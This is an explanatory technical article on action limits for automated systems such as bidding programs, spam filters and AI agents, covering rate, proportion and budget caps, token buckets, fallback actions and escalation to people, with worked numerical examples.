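# Action limits for automated systems: rate caps, ratio caps and escalation to people

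## What an action limit is and where the advice comes from

An action limit is a fixed bound on how much, how fast or in what proportion an automated system may act. Software outside the system's own model counts the actions and alerts a person to investigate when the count reaches the bound. A company might limit its bidding program to 2,000 bids an hour, or let its mail filter mark at most 60% of incoming messages as spam.

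Engineers set such limits because a system can take many wrong actions quickly while its code runs without error. For example, a program might bid in online auctions whenever the asking price is below its estimate of what the item is worth to the program's owner. Suppose the supplier of the price data starts quoting dollars instead of cents, so that an item that used to read 500 now reads 5. Every auction then looks like a bargain, and the program bids on all of them without any request failing or process crashing. At ten bids a second, it places 9,000 bids in the fifteen minutes an engineer might need to see an alert and find the cause.

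A mail filter can go wrong in much the same way. Suppose a million messages arrive each hour, 400,000 of them spam, and the filter relies partly on a table of senders' reputations. After an upgrade elsewhere in the company, the table comes back empty, so every sender is unknown, and the filter's model gives unknown senders high spam scores. If the filter marks 700,000 messages as spam in the next hour, at least 300,000 of them must be legitimate mail (ham), even though each one got a valid score and was handled according to that score.

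Although the figures are invented, this type of fault is real. *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 checklist by Breck, Cai and colleagues for machine-learning systems at Google, warns that outages and upgrades in a source system can change what an input means without producing values odd enough to set off other monitoring. Ordinary automation has the same weakness. Google has published an account of a storage cluster whose engineers left the first disk of each machine unused to improve performance. A year later, an automated routine treated machines with an unused first disk as empty and wiped the whole cluster. The data survived in copies stored elsewhere.

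### The 2015 passage

The advice to set action limits on machine-learning systems appears in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). The paper, by ten Google engineers, is about the maintenance costs that build up when a team puts a learned model into service quickly. It covers action limits in three sentences, in a section on changes in the outside world. For systems that act in the real world, such as a bidder or a spam filter, Sculley, Holt and colleagues suggest that engineers "set and enforce action limits as a sanity check". The limits should be "broad enough not to trigger spuriously". If the system hits one, automated alerts should fire and "trigger manual intervention or investigation".

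The paper gives no method for choosing a limit and no case in which one helped. Its acknowledgments credit "accumulated folk wisdom", which fairly describes the evidence behind the passage. The paper grew out of a shorter workshop version, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014), which had already listed changes in the external world among the hazards of running machine learning systems.

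Sculley and colleagues recommend that alerts lead to manual intervention, but a few lines later they cast doubt on it. They argue that because the outside world changes in real time, responses must also happen in real time. Paging a person "can be brittle for time-sensitive issues", they write, and systems that respond without direct human intervention are often worth building. The runaway bidder is a time-sensitive issue. If the limit only pages an engineer, the bidder will have made 9,000 excess bids by the time the engineer responds.

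The two pieces of advice fit together if "enforce" means that software blocks every bid beyond the cap of 2,000. The automated response is then complete before a person gets involved, and an engineer can take an hour to find the cause and decide when bidding may resume without the loss growing. But the paper doesn't state this explicitly, and a team could as easily take the passage to mean an alarm that sounds while the bids continue. The paper also doesn't specify what the system should do while it waits for a person, which is a harder question for a mail filter than for a bidder.

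Later writers did little to fill the gap. *Nitpicking Machine Learning Technical Debt* (McAteer, 2020), a commentary on the paper, restates the advice as a limit on actions "per unit of time". That suits the bidder but not the filter, whose normal volume varies with the volume of mail. The 2017 checklist, which Sculley co-wrote, has 28 tests, including one for regressions in prediction quality and one for returning to an earlier model, but none for action limits. This may be because Breck and colleagues deliberately left out general software practice. Their survey of Google teams also doesn't report how many set such limits.

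### An older practice in datacenters

Action limits were used outside machine learning first. Perot and Schulman (2018), in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, describe a service that Google has run since about 2009. Automated tools need its approval before they reboot, erase or retire machines. They justify the service with examples of accidents. In one, someone meant to send a single rack of machines for disk erasure, but a bug in the query sent every machine in Google's content delivery network, the servers that hold copies of content close to users. Cleaning up took two days. In another, a script for retiring old network switches worked properly until its underlying data changed, and then it matched all of the load balancers through which traffic entered the datacenters.

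The root causes were unrelated, but in each case the damage came from acting on too many machines at once. So Google put one check in front of all the tools instead of repairing each of them. A typical rule allows at most 1% of the load balancers in a datacenter to be retired in any hour. Nobody has to predict what might go wrong upstream for the check to work, and the same is true of a cap on bids. Perot and Schulman report that the service "prevented many outages" but give no count.

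### Kinds of limit

A rate cap limits the number of actions in a period, such as bids per hour. A proportion cap limits the share of cases that get one treatment, such as the share of messages that a filter marks as spam. A budget cap, such as a spending limit for an AI agent, limits the total money or resources a system may use. Google's rule for load balancers combines a rate with a proportion.

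The right limit depends on which fault the operator is worried about. A rate cap of 2,000 bids an hour would not stop a program from placing forty bids of $10,000 each. A daily budget cap would stop that, but would let the program spend the whole day's money in the first minute. The bidder probably needs both. A plain count works badly for the filter, because a limit high enough for Monday morning would hardly ever be reached on a Sunday night, however badly the filter behaved.

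Limits can also be hard or soft. A hard limit stops the action, and the operator on the spot cannot override it. A soft limit either warns and lets the action proceed, or stops the action unless the operator overrides it. The Google service's limits are soft. It refuses by default, but an engineer who must patch a security hole quickly can force an approval or loosen a rule. These overrides expire automatically after a set time, so nobody has to remember to restore the protection.

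A limit trips when the system reaches it. A false trip happens while the system is working as intended, for example when the bidder meets an unusually busy sale or the filter meets a real flood of spam. Sculley and colleagues wanted limits to be broad to avoid false trips, though a broad limit lets more damage through before it trips on a real fault. Escalation means sending the alert to more people, or starting an automatic response, if nobody answers it.

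### What happens between the trip and the decision

The fallback action is what the system does after a limit trips, until a person decides how to proceed. The same fallback action has quite different effects in the two running examples.

| Fallback action | Bidding program | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Stop acting | No bids go out; the owner misses good auctions | All mail reaches the inbox, spam included |
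| Slow down | Some bids still go out, good and bad alike | Some messages still go to the spam folder; the rest reach the inbox |
| Return to an earlier model | Bids follow older estimates of value | Newer kinds of spam get through |
| Hold cases for a person | Most auctions close before anyone looks | Mail arrives late |

Engineers often describe such choices as "fail open" or "fail closed". A door that fails closed stays locked when the power goes out, and one that fails open lets everybody through. The terms are clear enough for the bidder, which fails closed if it stops, because no money leaves. They are ambiguous for the spam filter, whose action is marking mail. If it stops marking, it has in one sense shut down, but all the mail comes in, which most people would call failing open. A design document that only asks for the filter to "fail closed" could mean that it marks nothing or that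 it lets no mail through, so it is safer to state what happens to the mail when the filter stops.

Stopping is also not always the cautious choice. *Release It!*, a handbook on running software, recommends a "governor", a control that slows automation down. O'Reilly's *Governor*, an excerpt from it, describes an outage at Reddit in which an autoscaler, a program that adds and removes servers as demand changes, read a partial configuration and shut down nearly every machine. DevPath's text on the same pattern says the aim is to slow things down enough for people to get involved. It advises adding resistance only in the unsafe direction, and its examples of unsafe actions are shutting down, deleting and blocking. Sending mail to the spam folder is close to blocking, so the filter's cap belongs on that action. Delivering some spam for an hour is usually the less harmful mistake, though it may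 not be in a company under attack by phishing mail.

Google's operating practice supports returning to an earlier state. In *Site Reliability Engineering*, Murphy, Beyer and colleagues (2016) say a service that receives an implausible configuration should keep running in its previous state and raise an alert. Breck and colleagues want operators to practise going back to an earlier model in quiet times, because they will need to do it fast in an emergency. Going back to an earlier model works when the new model is the problem. It would not help with the price feed that switched to dollars, because the old model reads the same feed.

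### Thresholds, bias checks and server rate limits

A decision threshold determines how the system handles a single case. If the filter's model gives a message a score of 0.93 and the threshold is 0.9, the message goes to the spam folder. An action limit applies instead to the number or share of messages that have gone there. Sculley and colleagues point out that people often set thresholds by hand, and that a threshold chosen for one model may be wrong once the model has updated on new data. If scores drift upward and the old threshold starts to catch legitimate mail, the share of mail marked as spam rises and a proportion cap may trip. The cap is also set by hand and goes out of date too. Their paper mentions learning thresholds from held-out data. Doing the same for action limits is risky, because a limit that follows the system's recent behaviour will also rise with a slowly growing fault.

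Just before action limits, the 2015 paper lists a check for prediction bias. In a healthy system, the distribution of predicted labels should usually match the distribution of observed ones, so if a filter marks 40% of mail as spam, about 40% should turn out to be spam. If a real spam campaign pushes the true share to 70%, a good filter marks 70% and passes the bias check, but a 60% cap trips even though the filter is working correctly. However, the bias check needs outcomes, and users may take days to correct a filter's mistakes, if they ever do, while a cap needs only a count. Both can miss a filter that marks the right amount of mail but the wrong messages, and the paper acknowledges that a model which merely predicts the average would pass the bias check.

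Action limits differ from the rate limits that servers impose on their clients, which many engineers will think of first. Red Hat describes that pattern, also called throttling, as a control in front of a service that keeps incoming traffic at a level the service can handle. The limit is based on the server's capacity. An auction site may accept a thousand requests a second from each customer, far more than the bidding program could sensibly need, so the runaway bidder would never reach the site's limit. Hitting a server's limit also doesn't normally call anyone to investigate; the client waits and tries again. Red Hat also mentions that customers of a cloud provider can throttle their own calls to control costs. That use is closer to an action limit, and becomes one if reaching the cap also triggers an alert and an investigation.

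### Which responses are automatic in 2026

Current practice still depends heavily on the people who receive alerts. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 37 academic and the rest from practitioners and vendors. In these sources, alerting is fully automated, but setting up the monitors and investigating what they find remain largely manual or only partly automated. Software enforces guardrails on its own, blocking or masking content that breaks a policy, and does some model retraining. Failures that such predefined responses don't cover go to people.

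Neither of these automated responses can replace an action limit. A guardrail checks one output at a time, and each of the 9,000 bids would look acceptable alone. Retraining takes time, and the new model might learn from the data that caused the problem. The reviewers also do not count an alert as a response unless something in the system changes, so a cap that stops the bids would count but one that only pages an engineer would not.

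The most frequently reported difficulty in the review is finding which component caused a fault after an alert. It appears in 31 sources, while 15 report trouble with thresholds and the quality of alerts. There is little evidence that this monitoring works. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine tested theirs in live production. These counts cover only published work, so they may understate what large companies do internally.

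Naveed and colleagues propose a catalogue that matches diagnosed causes to corrective actions, such as rolling back a release, switching to a fallback model or asking for human review. New responses would start as recommendations to operators, then run with human approval, and become automatic only after they have proved correct. This approach seems sensible for most faults, but it helps less in the first minutes after a bidder trips its cap, when nobody has diagnosed the cause yet. The operator then needs a fallback action that is tolerable whatever the cause is.

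## How a rate cap bounds damage, and how to choose the number

A rate cap limits the loss from a fault, as long as every action passes through the limiter. The worst loss is the number of actions the limiter allows before someone stops the system, multiplied by the largest loss one action can cause. Operators can estimate both numbers in advance.

Suppose the bidding program averages 1,000 bids an hour and a faulty bid costs its owner at most $2. A fault makes the program send 100,000 bids an hour, and an engineer shuts it down after 30 minutes. Without a cap, the program places 50,000 bids and can lose $100,000. If the limiter allows only 900 bids in the same half hour, the program can lose at most $1,800. The real loss would probably be smaller, because some of the 900 bids would not be faulty.

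### Token buckets and fixed windows

Engineers often enforce such a cap with a token bucket, which janert.me's *Traffic Shaping with the Token Bucket Algorithm* explains for network traffic. Applied to bids, it works like this:

1. The bucket starts with B tokens, which is also the most it can hold.
2. New tokens arrive at a constant rate r. If the bucket is full, they go to waste.
3. Each bid takes one token out.
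4. When the bucket is empty, the limiter blocks the bid or makes it wait for the next token. An action limit also alerts an engineer at this point.

In any period of length t, the program can use at most the B tokens in the bucket at the start and the r·t tokens that arrive during the period. So it can place at most B + r·t bids, however many it attempts. With a bucket of 100 tokens and a rate of 1,600 an hour, that gives 100 + 800 = 900 bids in half an hour, as in the example.

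The bucket size B sets the largest burst, and the refill rate r sets the long-run average. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, contrasts the method with fair queuing, which gives idle senders' bandwidth to active ones. A token bucket never does this, and an action limit shouldn't either, since spare network capacity is no reason to let a bidder place more bids.

The response time matters as much as the cap. In this example, the worst loss is $200 for the burst plus $3,200 for every hour the fault continues. If the alert arrives at night and nobody acts for eight hours, the bound is $25,800. A team can avoid this by making the first blocked bid stop all bidding until an engineer restarts it. The runaway program then empties the bucket in under four seconds and loses about $200, however long the engineer takes. However, a false trip also stops all bidding.

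A simpler limiter counts the bids in each clock hour and resets to zero on the hour. This fixed window allows twice the cap across its boundary. If the fault starts just after 9:59, the program can place 1,600 bids before 10:00 and another 1,600 immediately afterwards, for a total of 3,200 bids, or $6,400, in less than two minutes without exceeding the cap in either hour. ByteByteGo's *High Performance Rate Limiting at Databricks* describes the same weakness.

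A sliding window always counts the bids placed in the last 60 minutes, so it has no fixed boundary. It allows at most 1,600 bids in any hour, but the program can still place them all in the first minute. The damage in half an hour can therefore reach $3,200, compared with $1,800 for the token bucket.

### Choosing the cap

A cap should be high enough that normal activity rarely reaches it. The right number depends on how much the hourly count varies, which is easy to underestimate.

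One shortcut is to assume that bids follow a Poisson process, in which each bid arrives independently of the others at a constant average rate. The standard deviation of the hourly count is then the square root of the average, or about 32 for this bidder. A cap three standard deviations above the average would be about 1,095 bids an hour.

However, bids don't arrive independently, because many auctions open at the same time and demand changes over the day. Suppose the hourly counts in the logs have a standard deviation of 150. Then 1,095 is only 0.63 standard deviations above the average. If the counts follow a normal distribution, about 26% of ordinary hours exceed 1,095, and the engineers would get about six false alarms a day.

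The table compares possible caps for this bidder. The false-trip figures are based on the assumption that hourly counts are normally distributed, and the losses are for an assumed burst of 100 and a response after 30 minutes.

| Cap (bids an hour) | Standard deviations above average | Expected false trips | Worst loss in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,095 | 0.63 | 2,300 a year | $1,295 |
| 1,300 | 2 | 200 a year | $1,500 |
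| 1,450 | 3 | 12 a year | $1,650 |
| 1,600 | 4 | one in 3.6 years | $1,800 |
| 1,750 | 5 | one in 400 years | $1,950 |

Raising the cap from 1,450 to 1,600 adds $150 to the worst loss and removes nearly all of the false trips. The extra $150 is small compared with the $100,000 the same fault could cost without a cap. This supports the advice of Sculley and colleagues to keep limits broad, at least for faults that multiply activity many times over. But limits can be too broad. US regulators found that Merrill Lynch's trading limits were too loose to be useful.

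The number of limits also matters. A company with 200 such bidders, each with a cap of 1,600, should expect about one false trip a week across all of them. Each false trip takes an engineer's time and may make engineers more likely to ignore the next alert.

*Design Principles of Massive, Robust Prediction Systems* (Raeder, Stitelman and colleagues, 2012) describes how an advertising company with well over 1,000 automated targeting models decided which retrained models a person should examine. It doesn't describe caps on bids. The company's software compared the coefficients of the old and new versions of each model. It flagged a model if a t-test of the average change gave a value above 2 or below −2, or if the rank correlation between the two sets of coefficients was under 0.7. A t-value beyond 2 in either direction occurs about 5% of the time by chance, so retraining 1,000 models would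 flag around 50 even if nothing were wrong.

The company kept this manageable by making the flag easy to check. The software measured the performance of the old and new versions only for flagged models and put the results in a report for the examiner. If the examiner didn't approve the new version, the old one stayed in service while somebody investigated. Of the eight flagged models in the paper's sample results, five had become clearly worse, two had improved and one had hardly changed. A team that sets an action limit could similarly attach the likely explanations to the alert, such as the prices the bidder was reading and the list of sales that day.

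### Why real traffic trips caps more often

The estimate of one false trip in 3.6 years assumes that hourly activity follows a normal distribution, which makes extreme hours very rare. Real activity usually has more extreme hours, because sales, holidays and news events affect many auctions at once.

Even a few unusual hours can cause many more false trips. Suppose one hour in 500 falls during a big sale, when the bidder averages 1,700 bids instead of 1,000. The overall standard deviation rises only from 150 to 153, which an engineer looking at summary statistics wouldn't notice. But the year now contains about 17 sale hours, and bids exceed the cap of 1,600 in roughly 13 of them. Without the sales, the cap would trip falsely about once in 3.6 years.

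The average and standard deviation alone put only a loose limit on how often a cap will trip falsely. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution, limits the chance of a count at least four standard deviations above the average to 1 in 17. For hourly counts, that allows more than 500 false trips a year. Actual traffic is unlikely to trip the cap that often, but only data on the busiest hours can rule it out.

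Historical maxima are a better starting point because they need no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If next year's hours resemble last year's, a cap equal to last year's busiest hour will be exceeded about once next year on average, because each of the two years is equally likely to contain the busiest hour, the second busiest and so on. Setting the cap somewhat higher makes this rarer. A fault may have caused the busiest hour on record, so someone should check what happened in that hour before using it to set the cap.

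*Uber's Rate Limiting System* (Jiang, Gutal and Sheth, 2026) describes software that sets thousands of limits this way. On a fixed schedule, it collects several weeks of traffic data, takes the historical peaks, adds headroom and writes new limits. These limits protect Uber's internal services from overload by other programs, but the method would work equally well for limits on bids.

Seasonal baselines help when much of the variation is predictable. Suppose the bidder averages 860 bids an hour at night and 1,140 by day, with each period covering half the hours. Those averages account for most of the variation, and the standard deviation around each is only 54. Caps set four standard deviations above them would be about 1,075 at night and 1,355 by day. A fault that adds 300 bids an hour at night would then trip the night cap, but it would not trip the single cap of 1,600.

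Such baselines need enough history. Microsoft says that the adaptive alert thresholds in its Azure cloud service need at least three weeks of data to detect a weekly pattern, and that new rules send no alerts until they have three days of data and 30 samples. Three weeks of data wouldn't reveal an annual sale, but an operator who knows its date can raise the cap for that day and have the change expire automatically.

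The best check is to replay old data through the proposed limiter and count the trips. Engineers can also add artificial faults to the replay, such as ten times the usual bids or a 30% increase, and see how long the cap takes to trip. For a token bucket, they need the time of each bid, because hourly totals don't show short bursts. The bidder might place only 1,000 bids in an hour but 300 of them in the minute after a large auction opens, which would empty a bucket of 100 tokens. The false-trip rates in the table apply to hourly counts, so engineers need to check B separately.

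Uber also tests limits on live traffic before enforcing them. In what Jiang and colleagues call shadow mode, the software calculates the limits and shows which requests it would have dropped, but lets them all through. An operator could run a bidding cap this way for a few weeks, as long as something else protects the bidder in the meantime.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound is reliable only if no single action can lose more than the assumed maximum. If $2 is the average loss from a faulty bid and a few bids could lose $5,000, then 900 bids could lose far more than $1,800. The operator can put a separate limit on the size of each bid, or make each bid use tokens in proportion to the price it offers. Airbnb uses a similar method for a database that many of its services share. Its limiter used to count requests per second, but some requests put far more load on the database than others.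 Now each request uses tokens in proportion to its estimated load, and the limiter rejects requests once the caller's tokens run out.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) measured how far AI agents can overspend when only their number of steps is limited. These agents are programs that call a language model repeatedly, with a charge for each call. Several popular tools for building agents can limit the number of steps or turns. On a task that made the agent keep retrying, these limits allowed overshoots of up to 1,395% of the intended budget. The limits worked as designed, but they did not cap the cost of each step, and some models wrote much longer and therefore more expensive answers.

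A fault that does harm slowly can stay below a cap indefinitely. If a fault adds 500 bids an hour to the usual 1,000 or so, a cap of 1,600 trips only in busier hours, and those trips look like the result of ordinary peaks. At $2 a bid, the fault costs $1,000 an hour and passes $100,000 in just over four days. A fault that makes every bid bad without changing the number of bids costs $2,000 an hour, and counting bids will not detect it.

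A second cap over a longer period catches some faults that the first misses. The bidder averages 24,000 bids a day. If the hours vary independently, the daily total has a standard deviation of about 735, so a cap four standard deviations above the average is about 26,900. The fault that adds 500 bids an hour reaches that cap after 18 hours, by which time it has cost $18,000. In practice, busy hours tend to come together, so the daily total varies more and the cap would have to be looser. A fault that adds 100 bids an hour would stay under even the 26,900 cap.

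Harm can also move to actions that the limiter doesn't count. If the cap covers new bids, a faulty program may still raise its existing bids or buy items at a fixed price. This can happen without any intent, because a wrong estimate of value affects every way of buying. Khan gives the example of language models that produce hidden reasoning before they answer, which providers charge for but the caller's limit on output length doesn't cover. To reduce such gaps, *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs AI agents, counts many resources separately, including model calls, data read and written, and processor time. It also counts each use against the process responsible and every process above it, so an agent can't escape its budget by starting helpers.

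Finally, the program may run as many copies, each with its own counter. Ten bidding workers that each have a burst of 100 and a cap of 1,600 an hour can place 9,000 bids in half an hour and lose $18,000, ten times the intended bound. *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) describes the same problem for network traffic. If a company wants to limit a service to 100 megabits per second across ten sites but sets that limit at each site, the service may carry 1,000.

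Dividing the cap among the workers restores the bound but causes false trips, because one worker can't use another's unused bids. Each of the ten bidding workers would get a cap of 160 bids an hour. Each averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 47 if their counts vary independently. At least one worker would then exceed its cap in about two hours out of three, although the total would have stayed under 1,600 in almost all of those hours.

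The alternative is for the workers to share their counts, which takes time. Raghavan and colleagues point out that a distributed limiter can't both be perfectly accurate and respond instantly, because information about a change at one site takes time to reach the others. In one of their two designs, each site estimates the total demand and drops a fraction of its traffic equal to (demand − limit) / demand. Uber uses the same formula, so a caller at 1.5 times its limit loses a third of its requests. Jiang and colleagues say enforcement can lag two to three seconds behind the traffic. For the runaway bidder, three seconds is about 83 bids or $167, which is less than the burst allowance already costs.

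A cap that relies on a shared counter can stop working when the counter fails. Uber's limiter lets all traffic through if its central controllers become unavailable, so that it doesn't cause an outage. That is reasonable for protecting servers, but a bidder with the same setting would have no cap during the failure. It would be safer to give each worker a small local allowance and stop the worker when that runs out.

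### Reserving before the action or counting after it

A further problem with a budget cap is that an action's cost may be unknown until it finishes. The limiter can add up costs as they come in and stop the system when the total reaches the cap. Alternatively, it can reserve the action's maximum cost before the action starts and return the unused part afterwards.

A bidder with $1,000 left in its daily budget tries to bid $500 in each of ten auctions that close at noon. If the limiter counts only auctions the bidder has won, it records no spending before noon and allows all ten bids. The bidder may win them all and spend $5,000. If the limiter instead reserves $500 for each bid, it allows only two. The bidder stays within its budget, but if it loses both auctions, it has spent nothing and missed the other eight.

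If a system counts actions only after they finish, it can exceed its cap by the combined size of all the actions under way when the total reaches the cap. This overshoot is small if the system takes one small action at a time, but with large or simultaneous actions it can be larger than the cap. In *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?*, Bartak (2026) tested AI agents with a one-cent spending ceiling. They stopped only after their estimated usage had reached about 48 cents in one case and 40 in another. Bartak's test plan had described the control as a reservation, but the records showed that it stopped the agents after they had crossed the ceiling.

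Khan compared the two methods on the retrying task with a cap of two cents. Two tools that checked spending after each call exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while a program that reserved the cost first never did. The 30 runs were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the models' randomness, so they are closer to one demonstration than to 30 independent tests. In another 160 runs, most with randomness on, the reserving program also stayed within the cap every time.

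A budget check needs to reserve the amount an action may use, or agents acting at the same time can exceed the budget together. In another of Khan's experiments, three agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each made one call that used 23. All three checked the budget before any of them had recorded its use, so each found 60 units available, and together they used 69. This happened in all 30 trials. When Khan made each agent reserve an estimated 31 units, and allowed only one agent at a time to change the total, the first reservation left 29 units, which was too few for another, so the limiter refused the other two agents. The result was the same in Python and in Rust.

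That experiment also shows that reservation can block calls that the limit would have allowed. Two calls would have fitted within the 60 units, but the high estimate left room for only one. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. Asking the provider for an exact count of the input brought the ratio close to 1, but added between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds to each call. The estimate is easy for a bidder, because it can't pay more than it offers. But a bidder loses most of its auctions, so it ties up money it never spends.

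If every action costs no more than its reservation, and the reservations never add up to more than the cap, the total cost can't exceed the cap. According to Khan, this guarantee holds for language models if the estimate is never too low, the provider respects the limit on output length and reports its charges truthfully, and prices don't change during the session. Hidden reasoning breaks the condition on output length, so for models that use it Khan recommends the provider's own controls as the main limit.

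Reservation also requires a rule for actions whose outcome is unclear, such as when the connection drops after the system sends a request. *Agent libOS* releases the reservation if the action definitely never started. Otherwise, it counts the maximum against the budget unless it has a better measurement. This may waste some of the budget but keeps usage within the limit. Databricks uses reservation in a live service that runs language models for customers. It reserves the maximum output length that a customer specifies for a request, then returns the unused part to the customer's allowance.

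Some operators accept the overshoot to save time. According to ByteByteGo, Databricks' general-purpose limiter lets requests through by default, and its clients report their counts to a central service about every 100 milliseconds. Databricks aimed to keep the excess within about 5% of the limit. The limiter's token buckets can go below zero, so a customer who sends too much has to wait until new tokens have made up the difference. This wait can offset excess server load, which is harmless once it has passed, but it can't undo a bid that has already bought something. ByteByteGo adds that a system in which every excess request costs money would need a different design.

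### Fixed caps and adaptive caps

A fixed cap goes out of date as the business changes. If the bidder's normal activity grows by 3% a month, it averages about 1,430 bids an hour after a year. If the variation has grown in proportion, normal activity now exceeds the cap of 1,600 in about a fifth of all hours. Jiang and colleagues report that fixed limits at Uber became too strict for some services and too loose to protect others, and engineers had to adjust them by hand.

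Caps that software recalculates from recent activity avoid this work, but they can rise with a fault as easily as with legitimate growth. Suppose each day's cap is 1.6 times the average of the previous seven days, and a fault makes the bidder's activity grow by 2% a day. A fixed cap of 1,600 bids an hour would trip within 24 days. The adaptive cap stays about 48% above the bidder's current average, and after 90 days the bidder is placing 5,900 bids an hour. Random variation may have tripped the adaptive cap once or twice by then, but each trip would have looked like an ordinary busy hour. Without such variation, activity would have to grow by more than about 13% a day to trip the cap.

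Microsoft similarly warns that its adaptive thresholds suit large deviations better than slowly developing problems, which "probably won't trigger an alert". *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tested learned anomaly detectors, mostly on simulated robots, and found that as drift became stronger, the detection rate jumped from about 0% to about 100% over a narrow range. Every detector showed this jump, but its position depended on the detector's settings and the noise in the environment. Testing an adaptive cap only with fast-growing faults may therefore not reveal whether it catches slow ones.

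Sudden faults can also distort an adaptive cap if they last long enough. If the software sets each new cap 20% above the recent peak and a faulty bidder constantly runs at the cap, every update raises the cap by 20%. After ten updates it is about six times as high. Microsoft had a related problem with its alerts. Its *Generally available* (2022) says that long service problems used to affect the alert thresholds for a long time afterwards, and that the software now recognises prolonged outages and leaves them out of the calculation. An operator could similarly exclude all data recorded after a trip until someone has found the cause.

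Exclusion doesn't help with slow faults that never trip the cap, so an adaptive cap also needs a fixed ceiling that only a person can raise. The adaptive part can then follow daily and weekly patterns below the ceiling and detect smaller faults. With a ceiling of 2,000 bids an hour and a burst of 100, the bidder can lose at most $2,200 in half an hour, however far the adaptive cap has drifted.

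## Limits on proportions: how much mail a filter may call spam

On a quiet day, a mail filter can fail completely without reaching a cap on the number of messages it marks as spam. Suppose a service receives a million messages on a weekday and 400,000 on a Sunday, and about 45% are spam on both days. A cap on the count has to be well above the weekday figure of 450,000, say 600,000. If the filter breaks on a Sunday and marks every message as spam, the count reaches only 400,000, which is below the cap. But the share marked as spam rises from about 45% to 100%, which would exceed any sensible cap on the proportion.

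The 45% is realistic. The security company Kaspersky (2026) classed 44.99% of the world's email in 2025 as spam.

Some teams use the ratio of spam to ham instead of spam's share of all mail. If the share is s, the ratio is s / (1 − s), so 45% is 0.82 to 1 and 60% is 1.5 to 1. An engineer who wants a 60% cap but enters 0.6 into software that uses the ratio sets a cap of 37.5%, which the filter would exceed on almost every normal day. The ratio is useful for judging spam waves because it grows in proportion to the amount of spam if the amount of ham stays the same, so a rise from 0.82 to 1.5 means 83% more spam.

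### Setting the cap from past days

Suppose the service receives a million messages a day and its daily spam share averages 45%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A textbook formula gives a far smaller figure for the variation. If each message independently had a 45% chance of being spam, the standard deviation of the daily share would be

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05 points.

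This is the sampling error, and the real variation is 60 times as large. Like bids, messages don't arrive independently, because one spam campaign can send thousands of them. A cap set three sampling errors above the average would be 45.15%, and the filter would exceed it on nearly half of all normal days.

Statisticians call this overdispersion, and people who monitor hospitals meet it often. *p’*, a health department's guide to control charts, warns that very large samples can produce "limits so narrow that all points are outliers". The usual remedy is Laney's correction, for which *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* gives the formulas. Applied to mail, it works like this:

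1. For each day, subtract the average share from that day's share and divide by the day's sampling error. Call the result z.
2. Take the size of the change in z from each day to the next, average these changes and divide by 1.128. The result, σ_z, shows how many times larger the real variation is than the sampling error.
3. Set the limits at the average share plus or minus 3 × σ_z × the sampling error.

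For this service, σ_z is about 60 if the days vary independently, which puts the upper limit at 54%. The correction uses only changes between neighbouring days, so it underestimates the variation if high-spam days come in runs.

Assuming a normal distribution, a cap of 54% would trip on an ordinary day about once in two years, but it would also trip whenever a wave raised the amount of spam by 44% or more. A cap of 60% allows a rise of up to 83%, but more legitimate mail can go missing before it trips. On an average day, the filter can wrongly mark 150,000 messages as spam, or 27% of all legitimate mail, before it reaches 60%, compared with 90,000 for a cap of 54%. This example uses 60%, which is reasonable if large waves are fairly common and the team has other ways of finding smaller faults.

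A cap of 60% is five standard deviations above the average, but as with the bidder, most false trips will come on unusual days, such as during spam waves. APWG's *Trends Report Q2 2026* (2026), from an industry group that tracks phishing, lists 20,129 different phishing email campaigns in May 2026 and 45,156 in June. These counts suggest how quickly conditions can change, though they don't measure the change in mail volume.

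The share can also rise without any extra spam. If the service normally gets 550,000 legitimate messages and only 300,000 arrive on a public holiday, the usual 450,000 spam messages make up exactly 60% of the mail. Separate caps for weekdays, weekends and holidays would avoid this false trip.

The period over which the software calculates the spam share determines how quickly the cap trips. Suppose mail arrives evenly and the filter starts marking everything as spam at noon. If the software calculates the share since midnight, the morning's normal mail keeps it below 60% until 4:30 p.m. By then the filter has blocked about 103,000 legitimate messages. A share calculated over the previous hour reaches 60% after 16 minutes, with about 6,000 blocked. However, hourly shares probably vary more than daily ones, so the hourly cap needs to be based on past hourly shares and may have to be higher.

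The software also needs a minimum number of messages before it applies the cap. If 45% of mail is spam on average, six or more of the first ten messages after midnight will be spam by chance on about a quarter of days.

### Faults in one part of the mail

Suppose one email provider sends 10% of the service's mail, or 100,000 messages a day, of which 20% are normally spam. The provider changes its message format, and the filter starts marking 90% of the provider's messages as spam. The filter now marks 90,000 of them a day instead of 20,000, so it blocks 70,000 legitimate messages a day.

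The number of messages the filter marks as spam rises from 450,000 to 520,000, or 52% of all mail, so the 60% cap doesn't trip. Lowering the cap to 52% would catch this fault on an average day, but ordinary variation would then cause three or four false trips a year. Even if the filter marked every message from this provider, the total would reach only 53%. A fault in one slice can raise the total share by at most the slice's share of all mail times the fraction of the slice that is ham. Here that is 10% × 80%, or 8 points, and the cap is 15 points above the average.

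A separate cap for the provider would easily catch the fault. If the provider's daily spam share has a standard deviation of 4 points, a cap five standard deviations above its 20% average would be 40%, and the filter now marks 90% of the provider's mail as spam.

More caps mean more false trips, as they do for a company that runs many bidders. The table shows the trade-off for this provider and for a service with 100 similar slices, assuming that the slices vary independently and follow a normal distribution.

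| Cap for the slice | Ham the filter can block daily without a trip | False trips, one slice | False trips, 100 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 12,000 | one in 2 years | 49 a year |
| 36% | 16,000 | one in 86 years | 1.2 a year |
| 40% | 20,000 | one in 9,600 years | one in 96 years |

By this calculation, 100 caps set at five standard deviations would cause almost no false trips. In practice they cause more, because a campaign that hardly affects the total can dominate a small slice. If a campaign trips each slice's cap once every three years, the team gets about 33 false trips a year. Some campaigns will hit many slices on the same day, so the software should combine those trips into one alert.

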